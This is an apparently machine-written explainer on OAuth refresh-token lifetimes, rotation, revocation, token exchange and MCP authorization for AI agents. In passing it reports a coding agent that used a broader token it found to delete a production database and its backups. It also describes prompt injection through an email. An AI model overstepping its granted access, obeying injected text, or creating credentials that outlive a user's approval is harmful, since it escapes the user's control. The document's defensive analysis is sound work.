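# Credential Refresh and Token Lifetime Design for AI Agents

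## How an AI agent holds and renews access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a mailbox, changing a code repository or updating a customer record, and other software carries them out. The mailbox and the customer record are usually on someone else's server, which requires proof that the agent is authorized. This proof is typically a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. Many tokens expire after minutes or hours. Software then uses a second, longer-lived token to get a new one, often with nobody present. The rules for this renewal determine how long an agent keeps the access that a person gave it.

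The common framework for this is OAuth 2.0, published in 2012 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins with the practice that OAuth was meant to replace, in which people gave outside applications their passwords. An application with the password had far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The account holder could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth gives each application its own credential, with separate permissions and a separate lifetime.

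Access involves four parties. The user owns or controls the data. The agent, whose role Hardt calls by the general term "client", requests access to it. The authorization server checks who the user is, records what the user approves, and issues, renews and withdraws tokens. The resource server holds the data, such as mail or files, and accepts or rejects the token sent with each request. One machine can act as both servers, and one authorization server can issue tokens for many resource servers.

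### From the consent screen to the first refresh

Suppose a user wants an agent to go through her mailbox every morning and file the invoices. The agent's software sends her browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier and the scope it is requesting. Scope is the set of named permissions attached to a token, such as permission to read mail. She logs in through the authorization server, so her password never reaches the agent. The server then checks that she agrees to the request and records her approval. This recorded approval is the grant, and all later tokens are issued under it. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that represents the approval.)

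The browser then returns to the agent's software with a single-use authorization code, for which Hardt recommends a maximum lifetime of ten minutes. The software exchanges the code for an access token, which normally comes with its lifetime in seconds (3,600 in Hardt's examples). The authorization server may also issue a refresh token. It may grant less scope than the agent requested, in which case it must inform the agent.

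The agent can now send its first request, with the access token, to the mail service, which must check that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request. The token is often a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the companion standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define this as a token that anyone who has it can use without proving that they also hold a cryptographic key.

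Some minutes later, the access token expires. Either the next request fails with the error code "invalid_token", or the software has tracked the expiry time and doesn't send the request. In both cases, the software sends the refresh token to the authorization server, never to the mail service. The server returns a new access token and sometimes a new refresh token (under refresh token rotation, the server retires the old one at each use). The software then repeats any failed request, and the agent continues without the user seeing any of this.

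A refresh renews only the access token, according to *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), an IETF working draft. A refresh token obtains new access tokens under an existing approval and does not extend that approval. Hardt's rule on scope fits this reading, since it lets the agent request the original permissions or fewer at a refresh, but never more than the user granted. If the agent does not specify a scope, the request is treated as a request for all the original permissions.

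An agent's current access token may therefore show less access than the agent can get. For example, an agent may hold an access token that only allows it to read mail, and a refresh token that can also get it permission to send mail. An individual draft that appeared at the IETF in July 2026 would add a response field that tells the client about this difference, so that it can request the wider access when needed without a new authorization flow. This is convenient, and the narrower access token exposes less if it leaks. But the agent is then limited only by the scope of the grant, because its software can request a wider token.

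Revocation is the withdrawal of a token or a grant before it expires. The IETF's revocation standard, whose abstract appears in Muonics' *Oauth Workgroup RFCs*, defines a request that invalidates one token and, where applicable, others from the same grant. How quickly revocation takes effect depends partly on how the resource server checks tokens. Hardt allows an access token to be either a reference used to look up the authorization information or a signed statement that contains it. A resource server that checks only the signature and expiry time does not detect a revocation, so it keeps accepting the token until it expires. The exposure window is the time between the decision to withdraw authority and the last moment at which a service still honours it.

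An API key is a fixed string that a service issues to an account or a program, usually with no refresh step and often with no expiry date. If the key has no expiry date, the agent has nothing to renew and keeps its access until somebody deletes or replaces the key.

### Four durations

"How long does the agent have access?" can mean four different things.

| Duration | Counted from | Effect of a refresh | What stops at the end |
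|---|---|---|---|
| Access token's life | Issue of that token | Produces a new token with a new life | One access token |
| Idle timeout | The latest refresh | Restarts the count | Renewal, after a long enough silence |
| Absolute lifetime | The user's approval | None | All access under the grant |
| Life of the task | Start of the work | None | The need for access, but not the access |

Hardt's framework has a field for only the first of these. It doesn't specify when refresh tokens expire, describing them only as "typically long-lasting". Watson's draft is meant to fill this gap by adding two fields to the server's response, which give the time left on the idle timeout and on the authorization as a whole. In his example, a user grants access for ten days and the server requires a refresh at least every seven. On day 0, the server reports seven days and ten days. After a refresh on day 2,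 it reports seven and eight. After a refresh on day 7, it reports three for both, because the idle timeout must not extend past the end of the authorization. A client that waits eight days to use its first refresh token gets an error, even though the user's authorization has two days left.

Both limits already exist in products. *Refresh Tokens*, a documentation page from Dangl IT, lists a default absolute lifetime of 30 days and a default sliding lifetime (another name for the idle timeout) of 15 days. If an administrator sets the absolute lifetime to zero and turns on sliding expiry, only the sliding limit applies.

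Unlike the other lifetimes, the task's lifetime does not appear in any response field in Hardt or Watson. The authorization server cannot infer it either, because it has the scope but no description of the task. If the user only wanted last year's invoices for a tax return, the agent might finish by the first afternoon, but it would still have access to the mailbox the next morning.

### A daily agent over thirty days

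In this example of how the idle timeout differs from the absolute lifetime, access tokens last 10 minutes and the idle timeout is 7 days. The user approves access at 09:00 on day 0, and the agent works from 09:00 to 09:45 that day and every morning after. Each run uses five access tokens, issued at 09:00, 09:10, 09:20, 09:30 and 09:40.

Every refresh resets the idle timeout to seven days. The longest gap between refreshes runs from 09:40 one morning to 09:00 the next, so the time remaining never drops below six days and 40 minutes. The agent could miss six mornings in a row and still refresh in time. By the end of the run on day 365, the agent's software will have refreshed 1,829 times after a single click. With no absolute lifetime, only a revocation, a change of server policy or seven days without a refresh would end its access.

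Add an absolute lifetime of 30 days, and the same agent with the same habits comes to a halt:

| After the 09:00 exchange on | No absolute lifetime: idle time left | 30-day lifetime: idle time left | 30-day lifetime: approval left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 7 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| Day 1 | 7 days | 7 days | 29 days |
| Day 23 | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Day 24 | 7 days | 6 days | 6 days |
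| Day 29 | 7 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Day 30 | 7 days | Refresh refused | None |

From day 24 on, the idle timeout shrinks with the time left on the approval, as in Watson's example. On day 30 the server refuses the refresh at the start of that morning's run, and the agent has to go back to the user. The agent can't use a last access token to keep working after the approval ends, because Watson forbids access tokens that outlive the authorization. A refresh at 08:55 on day 30 would yield a token good for five minutes.

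Shorter access tokens would not have changed any of this. With one-minute tokens, the agent would need 45 per run instead of five, and without an absolute lifetime it would keep renewing its access for just as long. A short token lifetime does limit how long a thief can use a stolen access token and how long a resource server keeps accepting one after revocation.

The idle timeout is useful because, as Watson explains, it ensures that no very old but still valid credentials remain. However, it depends on how often software uses a grant, not on whether anyone still wants it. An agent that the user values and runs every eight days loses its access after the first run, while one that she forgot about in the spring keeps its access as long as it runs daily.

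Absolute lifetimes can also interrupt an agent's work. Watson expects unwanted interruptions to do the most harm in applications that work in the background on a user's calendar or inbox, much as the invoice agent does. He suggests that the application ask for renewed approval ahead of time, or that the authorization server offer a page where the user can extend a grant. The existing refresh tokens can then keep working, but a person has to approve the extension.

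### What is different when the client is an agent

The protocol works much the same way whatever kind of program the client is, and background applications were refreshing tokens long before language models could use tools. But several features of agents make the limits more important.

If an application runs only when a person opens it, a token refresh is at least weak evidence that the person is still interested in using it. Agents run unattended, so when a schedule starts an agent, a refresh is evidence only that the schedule still exists.

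Agents also act quickly. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) recounts how a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine job, found a token with enough permissions, and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, along with its volume-level backups. The deletion reportedly took nine seconds. This is a secondhand account in a blog post from a company that sells identity software. If the figure is right, though, a ten-minute token lasts more than sixty times as long as the deletion took, so expiry would not have helped much.

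Auth0 argues that a broad credential is tolerable in an ordinary back-end service partly because the service's code is fixed and an auditor can read it. In an agent, a language model decides what to do at run time, and its input may include text from strangers. An email in the user's inbox can contain a sentence that the model takes for an instruction. If the agent acts on it, the request looks ordinary to the resource server because the token is genuine and its scope is sufficient. Auth0 concludes that the credential's scope becomes one of the few remaining constraints, which seems right, and the same goes for its duration, because the longer an agent has access to the inbox, the more chances it has to read such an email.

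If an agent hands work to another agent and passes on a bearer token, the second agent has the same authority until the token expires, and the resource server cannot tell the two apart by the token alone. The first agent might also use its access to create something that remains after that access ends, such as a new key or a scheduled job.

### Acting for a user, or as itself

An agent can also act under its own identity instead of a user's grant, as a nightly maintenance agent in a company's cloud account might. Hardt calls this the client credentials grant. The agent authenticates to the authorization server with its own secret or key and receives an access token. It needs no consent screen because its authentication counts as the authorization, and the data is either under the agent's control or covered by an earlier arrangement with the server. Hardt permits this grant only for clients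 that can keep a secret, which excludes an agent whose credentials ship inside a desktop application.

Hardt adds that the server should not issue a refresh token in this case. The agent can still renew its access at any time by presenting its secret again to get another access token, so the secret serves the same purpose as a refresh token. Because no user approved the access, there is no approval from which to count an absolute lifetime. Access ends when someone changes or disables the secret, or removes the agent's permissions.

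Auth0 criticizes both delegation and agent-owned accounts. It says delegation gives the agent the same authority as the user. That is too strong a claim about OAuth, because the scope may be much narrower than what the user can do, though it may well describe products that offer only coarse scopes. An agent-owned account tends to have a static, broad credential with no link to any user, and a log that shows only that the service account acted. Auth0 proposes that the token identify both the agent as actor and the user on whose behalf it acts.

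### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on how well these limits work comes in very different kinds. Published standards, such as *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), establish what a conforming server must do, but not how many servers conform. Calculation and simulation can estimate how much an agent gets done before its token expires, but the estimate is only as good as the agent's assumed speed. Formal models can prove that a revocation reaches every delegate in systems that match the model. Controlled experiments come closer to practice because they put real agents under different permission rules, though on tasks that the experimenters chose. Measurements and surveys describe deployed systems. Measurements can count only what is visible from outside or in the data at hand, and surveys rely on what respondents know about their own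 credentials. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen but not how often it does. The many proposed designs show at most that somebody has worked out how to build the system described.

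## What the standards require of refresh and expiry

IETF documents use capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows a server to deviate for a good reason, and MAY makes the behavior optional. Many of the rules that determine how long an agent keeps its access use SHOULD or MAY, so a server can comply fully and still renew an agent's access for years.

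### The refresh request and response

When the invoice agent's access token expires at 09:10, its software (the client) sends a request to the authorization server's token endpoint, the address where the server issues tokens. Hardt defines three fields for this request. The "grant_type" field has the fixed value "refresh_token", the "refresh_token" field contains the refresh token, and the "scope" field is optional. If the client has its own secret or key, it must also use it to authenticate, and the server must check that the refresh token was issued to that client.

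The response contains the new access token and its type. The field for the token's lifetime is recommended but not required. A server that omits it should state the lifetime some other way, for example in its documentation.

A refresh request that asks for more scope than the user granted fails with the error "invalid_scope". A client can request a narrower access token without narrowing later refreshes. If the server also issues a new refresh token, Hardt requires that token to have exactly the same scope as the old one.

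Hardt uses a single error code, "invalid_grant", for a refresh token that is malformed, expired, revoked or issued to another client. The agent's software therefore can't tell whether the idle timeout expired, the user withdrew her approval, or the server detected a possible theft. If the software responds to every "invalid_grant" by sending the user back to the consent screen, it will also do so after a theft, and she may then give a new grant to a compromised machine.

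Hardt leaves nearly everything else about refresh tokens to the issuer: whether to provide one, how long it lasts, whether to replace it at each use, and whether to revoke the old one after replacing it. Refresh token lifetimes therefore depend on each issuer's settings.

The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework says that the server should show the user the requested scope and lifetime before she approves, but the client has no field for requesting a lifetime. An agent with one afternoon of work can ask for fewer permissions but has no standard way to ask for less time. IETF slides on an early version of the expiration draft included a question for the working group about whether parameters for requesting time-limited tokens would be useful. The July 2026 revision still defines only response fields.

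### Public clients and rotation

A stolen refresh token can do more harm if the client it was issued to cannot keep a secret. Hardt calls a client that can keep one confidential, and a program on a company's own server is usually in this group. A public client cannot, because it runs on the user's device, where anyone with access can extract a built-in secret. A coding agent installed on a laptop is normally a public client.

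A thief who copies a public client's plain refresh token can use it on its own, but using a confidential client's refresh token also requires the client's secret. The operator can disable the confidential client or change its secret, which Hardt notes is much faster than revoking a whole set of refresh tokens.

"The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework" (Hardt, 2012) mentions refresh token rotation only as an example of how to detect misuse. "Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security" (Lodderstedt et al., 2025) says that for public clients, the authorization server MUST either rotate refresh tokens or bind each one to a key that the client holds. For all clients, the server MUST limit each refresh token to the scope and resource servers that the user agreed to. It must also decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to issue refresh tokens to a given client at all.

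Their rule on time is weaker. Refresh tokens SHOULD expire after a period without use, which the server chooses, and the server MAY revoke them when the user changes her password or logs out. The rule does not require an absolute lifetime, so the agent in the earlier example that refreshed every morning for a year would comply. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) extends the guidance to threats discovered after the earlier documents.

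A developer who keeps a library's defaults may not get rotation. In Authlib, a library for building OAuth servers, the setting in *refresh_token.py* that issues a new refresh token at each refresh is off by default. Hardt's framework allows this, but for a public client, the newer guidance would require the developer to turn the setting on or bind the tokens to a key.

Rotation detects theft in the following way:

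1. The user approves the agent, and the server issues an access token and a refresh token, R1.
2. The agent's software sends R1 at the first refresh. The server returns a new access token and R2. It invalidates R1 but keeps a record that R2 came from it.
3. A thief who copied R1 from a log file sends it to the server.
4. The server recognizes R1 as a token that it has already replaced. A client that received R2 should have discarded R1, so the server takes the second use as a sign that someone else has a copy.
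5. The server revokes R2, which is the active token of the family. Nobody can now refresh under this grant, and the agent has to ask the user for a new one.

If the thief uses R1 first instead, the server gives R2 to the thief, and the agent later sends the invalid R1. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the server can't determine which party sent the invalid token. It revokes the active token either way, which stops the thief but also locks out the legitimate agent.

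The alarm depends on both parties using the stolen token or one of its successors. Suppose a thief copies the invoice agent's current refresh token after the morning run and uses it at 09:50. The agent doesn't refresh again until 09:00 the next day, so the thief can keep renewing for 23 hours and 10 minutes. After the alarm, the thief's last access token may work for up to ten more minutes, because the rotation rule covers only the refresh token.

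If the user has uninstalled the agent without revoking its grant, the agent will not use the stolen refresh token, so no second use reveals the theft. The thief can keep rotating the tokens, and each refresh restarts the idle timeout. Rotation is also weak against a thief with lasting access to the agent's storage, who can copy each new refresh token as it arrives.

### False alarms from parallel workers

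Rotation depends on one client using one token at a time. An agent that splits a job between several workers can violate this condition even if no token has been stolen.

Suppose two workers share the same stored tokens, and the access token expires at 09:10:

| Time | Worker A | Worker B | Authorization server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10:00.00 | Finds the access token expired, sends R1 | Finds the access token expired, reads R1 from storage | Receives R1 for the first time |
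| 09:10:00.05 | Waits | Sends R1 | Replaces R1 with R2 |
| 09:10:00.10 | Receives R2 and a ten-minute access token | Waits | Sees R1 again and revokes R2 |
| 09:10:00.15 | Continues working | Receives "invalid_grant" | Has no active refresh token for this grant |
| 09:20:00.00 | Sends R2, receives "invalid_grant" | Stopped | Refuses the refresh |

Worker A doesn't fail until ten minutes later, so the failure can look unrelated to the collision that caused it. The server receives R1 twice, as it would in a real theft.

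A single worker can have this problem too. If the server replaces R1 but the connection drops before R2 arrives, the worker still has only R1, and retrying with it triggers reuse detection. The same can happen when an operator restores an agent from a backup that contains an old refresh token, or copies its configuration to a second machine.

One remedy is a lock that lets only one worker refresh at a time. webdevkb's *Sender-Constrained Tokens (DPoP / mTLS) and Refresh Token Rotation* lists a distributed refresh lock among its considerations for designing a server-side token store. The worker that gets the lock must first reread the stored token, since another worker may have replaced it. If the access token is still expired, the worker refreshes it, saves both new tokens and releases the lock. This prevents simultaneous refreshes but doesn't help when the response to a refresh request is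 lost.

The server can instead accept R1 again for a short grace period after rotation. This accommodates both parallel workers and retries. However, a thief who uses R1 during that period won't trigger reuse detection either, so a grace period of a few seconds is easier to justify than one of several minutes.

Another option is to give each worker its own grant and refresh token, so that workers no longer compete to use the same one and the user can cut one off without stopping the others. This requires more consent screens and more tokens to track, so it poorly suits an agent that starts dozens of workers for one job. The server can also avoid the race by binding the refresh token to a key, which is the alternative to rotation for public clients. The server then doesn't have to replace the token at each use, so two workers can share it if both can sign with the key.

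### Tokens tied to a key

A sender-constrained token works only for a client that proves it holds a particular key. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained access tokens as well. They name two methods, certificates on the encrypted connection between client and server, and Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), defined in RFC 9449.

With DPoP, the agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests a token, it also sends the public key and a signed statement called a proof. The server ties the access token to the public key and, for public clients, ties the refresh token to it too. For each later request, the software signs a new proof that contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The resource server checks that the proof matches the request and that the signature matches the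 public key tied to the access token.

If a token is bound to a private key, a thief who finds it in a log file can't use it without that key. An agent that receives the token from another agent can't use it alone either, so the first agent must either share its key or sign each request.

DPoP is a stronger defense against copied tokens than rotation, because a copied token fails at its first use, while rotation can't detect the copy until the token is used a second time. DPoP doesn't limit how long the rightful agent has access, and it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the machine and can have the agent's software sign proofs. It also doesn't help if an email tricks the agent into misusing its own access, because the software will sign that request like any other.

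### Revocation and introspection

RFC 7009, the token revocation standard, requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends support for revoking access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens SHOULD also invalidate those from the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the server MAY also revoke the refresh token but does not have to. Software that "logs out" an agent by revoking its current access token may therefore leave the agent able to obtain new ones with its refresh token.

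Under RFC 7009, the client sends the revocation request, and the server checks that the token belongs to that client. The standard does not define a way for a user or administrator to cut off an agent that is misbehaving or has stopped responding, so they depend on whatever page or administrative tool the provider offers.

WorkOS, which sells login software, recommends revocation in a guide because it can invalidate a stolen access token immediately. Revocation has this immediate effect only if the resource server checks the token against the authorization server's records.

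Token introspection, defined in RFC 7662, lets a resource server check a token with the authorization server. The resource server sends the token and receives a response whose "active" field is either true or false. If the token is active, the response can also include its scope, expiry time, client and user. The resource server may cache the response to avoid repeating the check for every request, but not beyond the token's expiry time if the response includes one.

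Suppose the invoice agent gets a token at 09:10 and the user revokes its access at 09:12. A mail service that checks only the signature and expiry time accepts the token until 09:20. One that uses introspection but caches responses for a minute stops accepting it by 09:13. One that uses introspection on every request rejects the next request, but it has to make an extra query each time and depends on the authorization server being available. RFC 7662 leaves this choice to the operator.

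### Token exchange

An agent often needs to call a second service, or hand part of its work to another program, without passing on the token it already has. Under RFC 8693, it can send that token to an authorization server and receive a different one, such as a token that only a calendar service accepts. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for her.

RFC 8693 treats token exchange as a one-time event, so the old token's expiry time may influence the new one's but doesn't have to. Suppose an agent has a token that expires at 09:20 and exchanges it at 09:18. If the issuer gives the new token its usual lifetime of an hour, it expires at 10:18, 58 minutes after the old one.

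Revocation doesn't automatically carry over either. If the user revokes the first token at 09:19, the second continues to work unless the issuer has linked the two, which RFC 8693 leaves to the implementation. Researchers have used formal models to study how a revocation can reach all the work an agent has passed on.

A token exchange can also return a refresh token. RFC 8693 describes this as unusual when one temporary token replaces another, but allows it when a client needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. This is useful for a long job that a user starts and then leaves to run, but it also lets an agent with two minutes of access left start a new series of refreshes. The standard doesn't require those refreshes to stop when the original approval ends, so the issuer has to add that limit.

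### Kerberos tickets with a last renewal time

Kerberos, a login protocol common in company networks, handles the same problem more strictly. Its credentials are called tickets. A central server issues the user's main ticket, which her software uses to get a separate ticket for each service.

Under RFC 4120, a renewable ticket has two end times. The first is when the current ticket expires, and the second is the latest time to which renewals can extend it. At each renewal, the server issues a ticket with a later first end time and the same second end time.

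For example, suppose a user logs in at 09:00 on a Monday and gets a ticket that lasts ten hours and can be renewed for seven days. If her software renews it at 18:00, the new ticket expires at 04:00 on Tuesday. If the software keeps renewing the ticket and does so at 03:00 the following Monday, the server sets the new ticket to expire at 09:00, when the seven days end, instead of 13:00. The ticket cannot be renewed after that.

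The client can ask for both end times when it first requests the ticket, and the server grants them up to the limits of its own policy. A ticket for an individual service can't be issued with an expiry time later than that of the main ticket used to get it. OAuth's framework has no field for requesting end times, and token exchange has no rule that a new token must expire no later than the token used to get it.

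Kerberos would suit the invoice agent poorly, though. Software must renew a ticket before it expires, and a ten-hour ticket would expire between one morning's run and the next unless something renewed it overnight. Many unattended programs instead store a long-term key and log in again with it to get a new ticket, which has its own seven-day renewal limit. The limit applies only to each ticket, so a program that holds the key or password can keep getting new ones, much as an agent with its own client secret can always request another access token.

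### The OAuth expiration draft

The OAuth working group's expiration draft would provide a way to report such limits to clients, but it wouldn't make the limits compulsory. It began as Watson (2025), *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Consent Expiration*, and its two fields appeared in early slides as "refresh_token_expires_in" and "consent_expires_in". The working group opened a call for adoption in November 2025. The draft is now a working group document by Watson, and its title uses "authorization" instead of "consent". The latest revision found is number 03, dated 6 July 2026. Its intended status is Informational, so publishing it in its present form would not make it an internet standard.

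The fields are now called "refresh_token_timeout" and "authorization_expires_in". Both are in seconds, so 604,800 means a week. If a limit exists, a server that follows the draft must report it whenever it issues a refresh token.

In the July revision, Watson adds that a server may return only one of the two fields. If it returns only "refresh_token_timeout", the user's authorization has no end date, and the client can keep it active by refreshing before the timeout. The invoice agent was in this situation when no absolute lifetime was set. The draft gives servers a standard way to describe it, so the agent's software can at least detect it and warn the user.

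If both fields are missing, the client can't tell whether access is indefinite or the server doesn't support the draft. Watson resolves this by having servers that grant indefinite access declare their support for the draft in their published settings. Even if one response contains no limit, a client must not assume that access will remain indefinite, because a later response may contain one.

The reported time can be too short for some of the agent's permissions, because an authorization's lifetime depends on its scopes. A user might allow access to her calendar for a month but let the agent identify her indefinitely, and a single field can't show both. Watson recommends reporting the shorter time, but acknowledges that the client might then ask for approval too early. The client could avoid this by keeping a separate refresh token for each kind of access, but the user would then get more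 consent requests.

The draft is stricter about expiry order and does not let any token outlive the user's authorization. A server could in principle issue refresh tokens that expire later than the authorization and check both dates each time, but Watson considers this a dangerous source of bugs that could give a client data after the authorization has ended. The draft has no specific rule for tokens obtained through an exchange.

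The server sends both fields to the client, so the user sees them only if the agent's developer chooses to display them. Watson also wants servers that support introspection of refresh tokens to include both values in their introspection responses. Introspection must not restart the idle timeout, so an authorized monitoring tool could check how long a grant has left without extending it.

### What MCP requires

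The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that connects AI applications to external tools and services. Its authorization rules build on a draft of OAuth 2.1, the successor to OAuth 2.0 that is meant to incorporate the recommendations of Lodderstedt and colleagues. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 was current as of September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026).

Model Context Protocol (2026) states that authorization servers SHOULD issue short-lived access tokens, but does not define "short-lived". Arcade, which sells tools for agents, has published a contributor's account of the protocol's refresh rules that gives 15 minutes as an example. The protocol also states that authorization servers MUST rotate refresh tokens for public clients, whereas Lodderstedt and colleagues accept a token bound to a key as an alternative. Since many MCP clients run on a user's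 own computer, the parallel-worker problem is likely to affect them.

MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards the token it received from an agent to another service. A tool server that reads the user's calendar from a separate provider therefore needs its own token for that provider. The user's access then depends on two authorizations with separate lifetimes. Revoking the agent's token for the tool server may not end the tool server's access to the calendar.

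The agent's software partly determines whether the agent gets a refresh token. Some authorization servers use a scope called "offline_access" for this. The Model Context Protocol's guidance on refresh tokens treats this scope as a client preference for long-lived access, so a tool server shouldn't list it among the permissions that a request needs. The authorization server can check whether the client registered itself as able to use refresh tokens. But the client supplies this information itself, and the Model Context Protocol proposal acknowledges that a malicious client could claim the ability just to get long-lived tokens. The proposal lets authorization servers add checks, such as a list of approved domains or a review of the client's reputation.

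These rules don't cover every MCP connection. The November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* makes authorization optional. Connections over HTTP SHOULD follow the rules if they use authorization, but local tool servers that communicate with the agent through standard input and output SHOULD NOT follow them. A Model Context Protocol working draft from before the July 2026 revision has local servers take their credentials from the environment (the settings of the computer they run on). In practice this can be an API key with no expiry date, to which MCP's rules on short lifetimes and rotation don't apply.

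### The rules compared

| Rule | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh in OAuth 2.0 (Hardt) | A refresh cannot add scope to the grant | Refresh token lifetime, rotation, and whether the task still needs the access |
| Protection of public clients (Lodderstedt and colleagues) | Refresh tokens rotate or are bound to a key | How soon a theft comes to light, and how to handle parallel workers |
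| Expiry after inactivity (Lodderstedt and colleagues) | Unused refresh tokens should expire | The length of the timeout, and any limit on a grant in regular use |
| Sender constraint (RFC 9449) | A copied token fails without the private key | How long the rightful agent has access, and misuse by the agent itself |
| Revocation (RFC 7009) | A client can withdraw its refresh token | When resource servers stop accepting access tokens, and how users cut off an agent |
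| Introspection (RFC 7662) | A resource server can ask whether a token is active | Whether it asks, and how long it stores the answer |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | A client can get a separate token for another service | Whether the new token ends when the old one expires or is revoked |
| Renewable tickets (RFC 4120) | No renewal can extend a ticket past a fixed time | New logins with a stored key or password |
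| Expiration draft (Watson) | Clients learn of any idle timeout or end date | Whether either limit exists, and whether the user sees it |
| MCP, July 2026 (Model Context Protocol) | Refresh tokens for public clients rotate | The meaning of "short-lived", and credentials taken from the environment |

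## How renewal can extend authority beyond what a person approved

Renewal can extend an agent's authority beyond what a person approved, even though a refresh cannot add scope to a grant on a server that follows the standards. The scope does not determine how long the agent keeps its permissions, which files they will cover next month, or what the agent uses them for. An agent can also use its scope to create further credentials, which may keep working after the grant has ended.

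### One approval, from January to June

Suppose a project lead wants an assistant to read the project folder every Monday and write a summary for the team. She approves one permission to read the folder and another to connect it to other tools, because the summaries appear on a dashboard. The idle timeout is 90 days, and the grant has no absolute lifetime.

| Date | Event | What grows |
|---|---|---|
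| Monday 12 January | The lead approves the assistant, which does its first run | |
| Monday 9 February | The assistant creates an API key with no expiry date, so that the dashboard can read the folder | Derived credentials |
| Sunday 12 April | The approval is 90 days old, and the assistant keeps renewing | Time |
| Friday 17 April | The finance team moves payroll files into the folder | Reach |
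| Friday 29 May | The project closes | Purpose |
| Monday 15 June | The assistant does its 23rd run | |

Every step is ordinary office work, and the scope on 15 June is the same as on 12 January.

### Time

The assistant's software refreshes once every Monday after the first, for a total of 22 refreshes by 15 June. Because the refreshes are seven days apart, the idle timeout has about 83 days left at each one.

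Microsoft's defaults are similar. Its page on refresh tokens gives a default lifetime of 90 days for most applications, and each use replaces the token with a fresh one. In a 2017 post, the company described this as constant renewal on a device in active use. The 90-day lifetime therefore limits only how long the weekly assistant can go between uses, not how long it can keep its access.

If the server recorded no end date, a refresh in June is still within the existing authorization, as Watson defines it. The lead probably meant the authorization to end with the project, so she can fairly say that she never agreed to the June renewal, even though it breaks no rule.

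An absolute lifetime of 90 days would have ended the grant on 12 April, five days before the payroll files arrived, but it might not have helped. The assistant would have asked the lead for a new approval on Monday 13 April. The project was still running and the folder was still harmless, so she would have had no reason to refuse, and the new approval would have lasted until 12 July. A time limit prompts someone to review the grant, but the review can only catch changes that have already happened.

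### Reach

Permission to read a folder normally covers whatever the folder contains at the time of each read request. If payroll files are added after a lead approves an assistant's access, the assistant can read them on its next run, and the change doesn't trigger a new approval prompt from the authorization server.

A client needs the user's consent again when it requests a new permission, but not when a new file falls under a permission the user already granted. *Scopes and permissions in the Microsoft identity platform* gives the example of a client that can already read a user's mail and now needs access to her contacts too. The client has to send her back to a consent prompt that lists both permissions.

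The user's own access can also change. When one service calls another for a user, Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow passes along the user's identity and permissions, while roles stay attached to the user and never to the application. This helps stop an application from doing more than its user can. But if an assistant has permission to read every file its user can open, and the user later joins the human resources team, the assistant may be able to read that team's files too.

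Agents can also acquire new functions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent permissions, calls this tool-set drift. An agent approved to read a calendar might later gain an email or payment tool, or the operator of a tool server might change a tool's description. The agent can then do more without any new code, and the review recommends a new approval or a new scope in such cases.

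Access can also widen by accident. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports a case from a production platform for businesses. A gateway was supposed to tie each session to one workspace. When that failed, it silently fell back to a global login, and later requests reached resources outside the user's intended boundary. The fix was to make the request fail instead. This is a single case on an unnamed platform, and it involved a failed session binding, with no mention of a token refresh. Still, it shows that a user can approve narrow access and get wider access without any attacker involved.

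### Purpose

After 29 May, the task no longer needs access, but the assistant's token still works. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "files.read" does not specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients or that access should expire when the task is done. The file service therefore treats a request on 15 June as valid, just as it did in January.

A task can also move into a riskier phase while the agent stays the same. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, use the example of a coding agent that goes from editing and testing to publishing its changes. The model, its software and its list of tools can be identical, but the next action affects other people.

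Their formal model separates two questions. The first is whether an action stays within a limit that the user set. Each grant has a fixed ceiling, B, which is the set of effects that the user allows. Whatever authority the agent proposes to use, a monitor outside the agent's control cuts it down to the part inside B:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can then fall outside what some user allowed, if the monitor sees every protected action and never underestimates its effects. To settle the second question, whether the grant still applies, each grant also lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid, such as an update to the agent's memory or the start of a new phase. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the next action would be inside B.

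OAuth's rule against adding scope at a refresh works like the ceiling, but OAuth has no equivalent of the list of permitted changes. With such a list, the grant in the example could have been suspended on 29 May if the monitor had detected that the project was closed. If the lead had defined the ceiling by the folder's path, it would not have kept the assistant away from the payroll files, because the new files are at that path. The proof would still hold on 15 June while the assistant was reading salaries.

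*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that change as they learn. A safety evaluation of version 17 of an agent's software can still be authentic and unexpired but no longer apply once the agent has become version 18. The paper proposes recalculating the agent's authority after a relevant change, which may mean keeping only the parts that the old evidence still supports. Applied to the January approval, this would let the assistant keep reading project documents after 17 April, but it would need a new decision before reading the payroll files.

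### Derived credentials

A derived credential is a token, key or scheduled job that is created under another credential and can outlast it. The dashboard's key is an example. The assistant created it with a permission the lead had given, and it has no expiry date. If she revokes the assistant's grant on 15 June, the refreshes stop, but the dashboard continues to read the folder, including the payroll files.

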